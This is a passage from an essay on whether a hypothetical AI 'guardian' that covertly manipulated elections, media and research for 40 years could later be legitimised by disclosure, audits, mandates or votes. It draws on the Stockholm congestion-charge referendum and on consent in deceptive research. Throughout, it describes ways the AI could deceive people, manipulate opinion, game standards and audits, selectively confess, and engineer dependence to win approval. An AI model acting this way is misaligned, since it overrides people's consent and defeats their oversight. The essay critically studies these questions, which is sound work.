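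Even so, learning that the charge worked doesn't fully explain why people's opinions changed. By 2011, support had more than tripled from its low point even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion. More than half of the people who came to view it more favourably during the trial later said they hadn't changed their minds. Börjesson attributes the shift to people preferring whatever is already in place. Eliasson considers several explanations, then asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose unpopular policies because voters will like them afterwards. He says his findings can't answer this. The question is much more pressing for 40 years of covert rule than for seven months of an openly announced charge.

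### Asking first for a general mandate

The guardian could have asked in year 0 for permission to act secretly, without saying what it would do. Medical researchers have worked out a version of this for experiments that depend on deception. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, called it "second order consent", and Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, suggest wording for the consent form. Volunteers would read that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent ethics committee has checked that the form describes the main risks and benefits accurately, and that they will receive an explanation at the end.

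Miller and colleagues don't think the explanation is enough without the warning. In their view, a debriefing doesn't cancel the wrong of deceiving somebody, just as compensation doesn't cancel the violation of a right. By this standard, the guardian's disclosure in year 40 is only the last of the three steps in a proper procedure.

A political version might be a vote in year 0 on whether an AI may secretly act to prevent wars for the next ten years, while a human committee watches everything it does. The main drawback is that voters might suspect the AI of interfering in every election. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers falsely told students to expect painful electric shocks. Students who had heard that psychologists sometimes deceive people were just as anxious as the others, so a warning doesn't always spoil the deception. But this warning was weaker than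 the one Miller and colleagues recommend, and the deception had to last only as long as the experiment.

The committee also has a difficult job. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* points out that participants have different ethical, religious and personal concerns, which may be impossible to check without discussing the details. A committee could confirm that the guardian's plan would physically harm nobody, but not that a candidate wouldn't mind losing an election that the guardian had arranged.

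In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, Clarke proposes a form of indirect consent, and claims only that it lets some deceived participants choose rationally and autonomously to take part. That is enough for an experiment, which needs only willing volunteers, since anyone else can decline. A government with a mandate for covert rule would also rule people who voted against the mandate and children born after the vote, so the mandate would at least have to be narrow and come up for renewal.

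A guardian that can predict people's answers could test thousands of wordings without asking anybody, choose the one most likely to win approval, and propose it in the week after a war scare. This is much harder if other people write the question and fix the date well in advance.

### Standards written down beforehand

Voters whose opinions have shifted can still measure the guardian against standards that nobody can revise. Stockholm did this on a small scale with its congestion charges. According to Eliasson's overview *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014), officials set a target beforehand of cutting traffic across the charging boundary by 10 to 15%, and traffic fell by about 22%. Because the outcome would affect a referendum, evaluators also studied emissions, road safety, public transport and much else, and produced almost 30 reports.

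A public commission in year 0 could similarly have written down what levels of war deaths, poverty and press freedom it would count as success. A published fingerprint, like the ones for the guardian's logs, would show that nobody had edited the list since. No such commission existed because the public didn't know about the guardian, but election laws and criminal codes already existed in year 0. The guardian did badly by those standards, no matter how peaceful the next 40 years were.

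Updating old standards could correct bad ones, but if the commission revised its list every ten years under covert rule, each revision would give the guardian another chance to influence the standards by which people would judge it. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people about their preferences again from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because people whose preferences an AI has already locked in may just repeat them.

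A guardian that has read the list can also tailor its actions to it. If the standard is the number of wars between states, the guardian could let civil wars continue and still score perfectly. If it can influence the commission, it can instead suggest targets it already expects to meet.

### People the guardian left alone

Researchers also compared Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no congestion charge. The cities were similar in most of the things that affect opinions about charging, such as concern for the environment, but residents of Helsinki and Lyon were much less favourable, with attitudes close to those in Stockholm before the trial. This suggests that living with the charge made the difference. It doesn't show whose judgment was better, because people in the other two cities hadn't got used to paying but also hadn't seen what the charge did.

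The guardian could have left one country alone for 40 years and then asked its people to judge its rule. To keep them free of its influence, it would have had to block the films, news and research it had steered elsewhere, probably by isolating them without their consent. They would also have gone without its help, although they might still have been saved if it prevented a major war. If the guardian chose the country, it could have chosen one whose people it expected to approve.

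An easier method is to consult a few people beforehand, as researchers did for the antidepressant trial when they asked potential participants what they thought of being temporarily deceived. In year 0, the guardian could have described its plan to 500 people drawn by a lottery it didn't control. But they would have faced the same choice as law firms entrusted with its records, between leaking the secret and becoming the guardian's accomplices. And if the guardian could predict their answers, it might hold the lottery only if it expected them to approve.

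By year 40 it is too late to create a group of this kind, and an existing one would be hard to find. Talgatova (2026), reviewing research on how states control information, writes that researchers still need to understand why some people resist official narratives better than others. A voter who dislikes the guardian may have escaped its influence or may just be contrary.

### Confessing the influence as well as the acts

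To know what the guardian did to her, a voter needs to see which stories it showed her, what it kept from her, and what effect it intended, not just a list of what it did to elections and laboratories. She can then try Christman's test and ask whether she would disown any of her opinions. The debriefing studies suggest that she would need a full explanation rather than a short notice.

Such a disclosure could be unpleasant. Miller and colleagues report that learning about a deception distresses at least some research participants, and they expect patients to take it worse than psychology students, because patients trust their doctors to be truthful. To give each voter this account, the guardian would also need to have kept a detailed file on her for decades, and some people would mind the file more than the stories.

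The confession may itself win people over. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, start from the finding that people who admit a wrong before anyone else reveals it seem more trustworthy than those exposed by others. They add that recent work suggests detail is important to this effect. A frank and detailed account of 40 years of manipulation might therefore raise approval of the guardian whether or not its rule was justified, which makes approval poor evidence that it was.

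A guardian that could predict how people would react to its disclosures would confess only what they would forgive or were bound to discover. It would be better for an outside body to publish its findings first and let the guardian respond, though it would still need a way to find out what the guardian had done.

### Help for the critics

Brocas and Carrillo also consider voters who can investigate for themselves. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1.5 to the voters, a wrong one nothing, and reserving judgment 1, which is why they approve at two-thirds confidence. If discovering the truth reduces their payoff by 0.3, they will investigate unless they are already at least 80% sure. The guardian therefore has to keep opening files until the voters are 80% sure, and an unjustified guardian wins approval in 25% of cases instead of 50%. If investigating reduces their payoff by only 0.03, an unjustified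 guardian wins approval in about 2% of cases.

The voters in this model never investigate, because the guardian always gives them enough information that investigating isn't worthwhile. A well-funded team of critics might therefore be doing its job even if it found nothing.

In the model, an investigation reveals the truth, but the guardian's critics could not count on that. They would need historians, statisticians and AI systems to read 40 years of records, and the guardian has been steering research all that time. An AI trained on the period's news could share its slant. One trained and stored offline before year 0 would be free of that influence but very out of date. Independent help is also expensive, and the guardian shouldn't choose who gets the money.

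A superintelligence can probably predict which files an expert will ask for, but presumably not the result of a fair dice roll, so critics can check its archive by drawing entries at random after it has handed the archive over. If it has falsified 1% of the entries and critics draw 300, the chance that their sample contains no false entries is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). This check works only where outside evidence can expose a false entry, and, like the fingerprints, it can't reveal an act the guardian never recorded.

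### Voting again after the guardian has gone

If the guardian gives up power and the public votes several times afterwards, people can see how they feel without its rule. On the original figures of 80% and 30%, two independent yes votes would raise the historian's confidence to 88%, and three would raise it to 95%. But repeated votes by the same people, with the same upbringing, aren't independent. If the guardian's influence on them is permanent, a second yes gives the historian no further evidence. Nobody knows how long to wait, either. Talgatova writes that the long-term effects of information control on public opinion remain unsettled.

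A series of votes can at least show whether approval lasts. In Stockholm, support for the charge kept growing after the referendum and passed 70% by 2013. In 2016, when the city raised the peak charge and extended the system to a bypass, support fell to 60%. That fall may reflect the changes more than second thoughts about the original scheme. A vote in year 50 would likewise be meant to judge the 40 years before the guardian left, but voters could be judging the ten years since.

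The biggest drawback of having the guardian withdraw before a vote is that it would no longer be there to prevent a war. It could also use its departure to influence the vote. If hospitals, power stations and banks had come to depend on its quiet corrections, its absence would cause chaos and people would vote to have it back. The guardian could bring this about without sabotage, by foreseeing the trouble and not preparing these institutions for it.

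Gothenburg, which introduced its own congestion charge in 2013, shows how dependence can weaken a no vote. In a consultative referendum in September 2014, 55% voted to abolish the charge. Politicians kept it because, according to Börjesson, they were using the revenue to pay for a large package of transport projects. A public that voted against the guardian might also have commitments that depended on it.

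### Which methods could help authorise the rule

Of these methods, only a mandate from year 0 could have made any of the guardian's secret acts permissible at the time, and the guardian in the example never asked for one. Such a mandate would have covered only the acts voters had in mind, and it might not have applied to people who refused it.

Written standards and the opinions of people the guardian left alone would improve the evidence, but they wouldn't authorise anything. If people in an isolated country judged that the guardian had ruled well, their judgment might persuade the historian, but they couldn't waive the complaint of the scientist who lost her grant.

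By confessing its influence and helping its critics, the guardian also improves the evidence and can make later consent more informed. The scientist can't properly give up her claim until she knows what the guardian took from her and how it may have affected her willingness to forgive.

If the guardian steps down before the vote, people have a real chance to refuse. A yes vote could then authorise it to return and rule openly for a fixed term, with a way to remove it.
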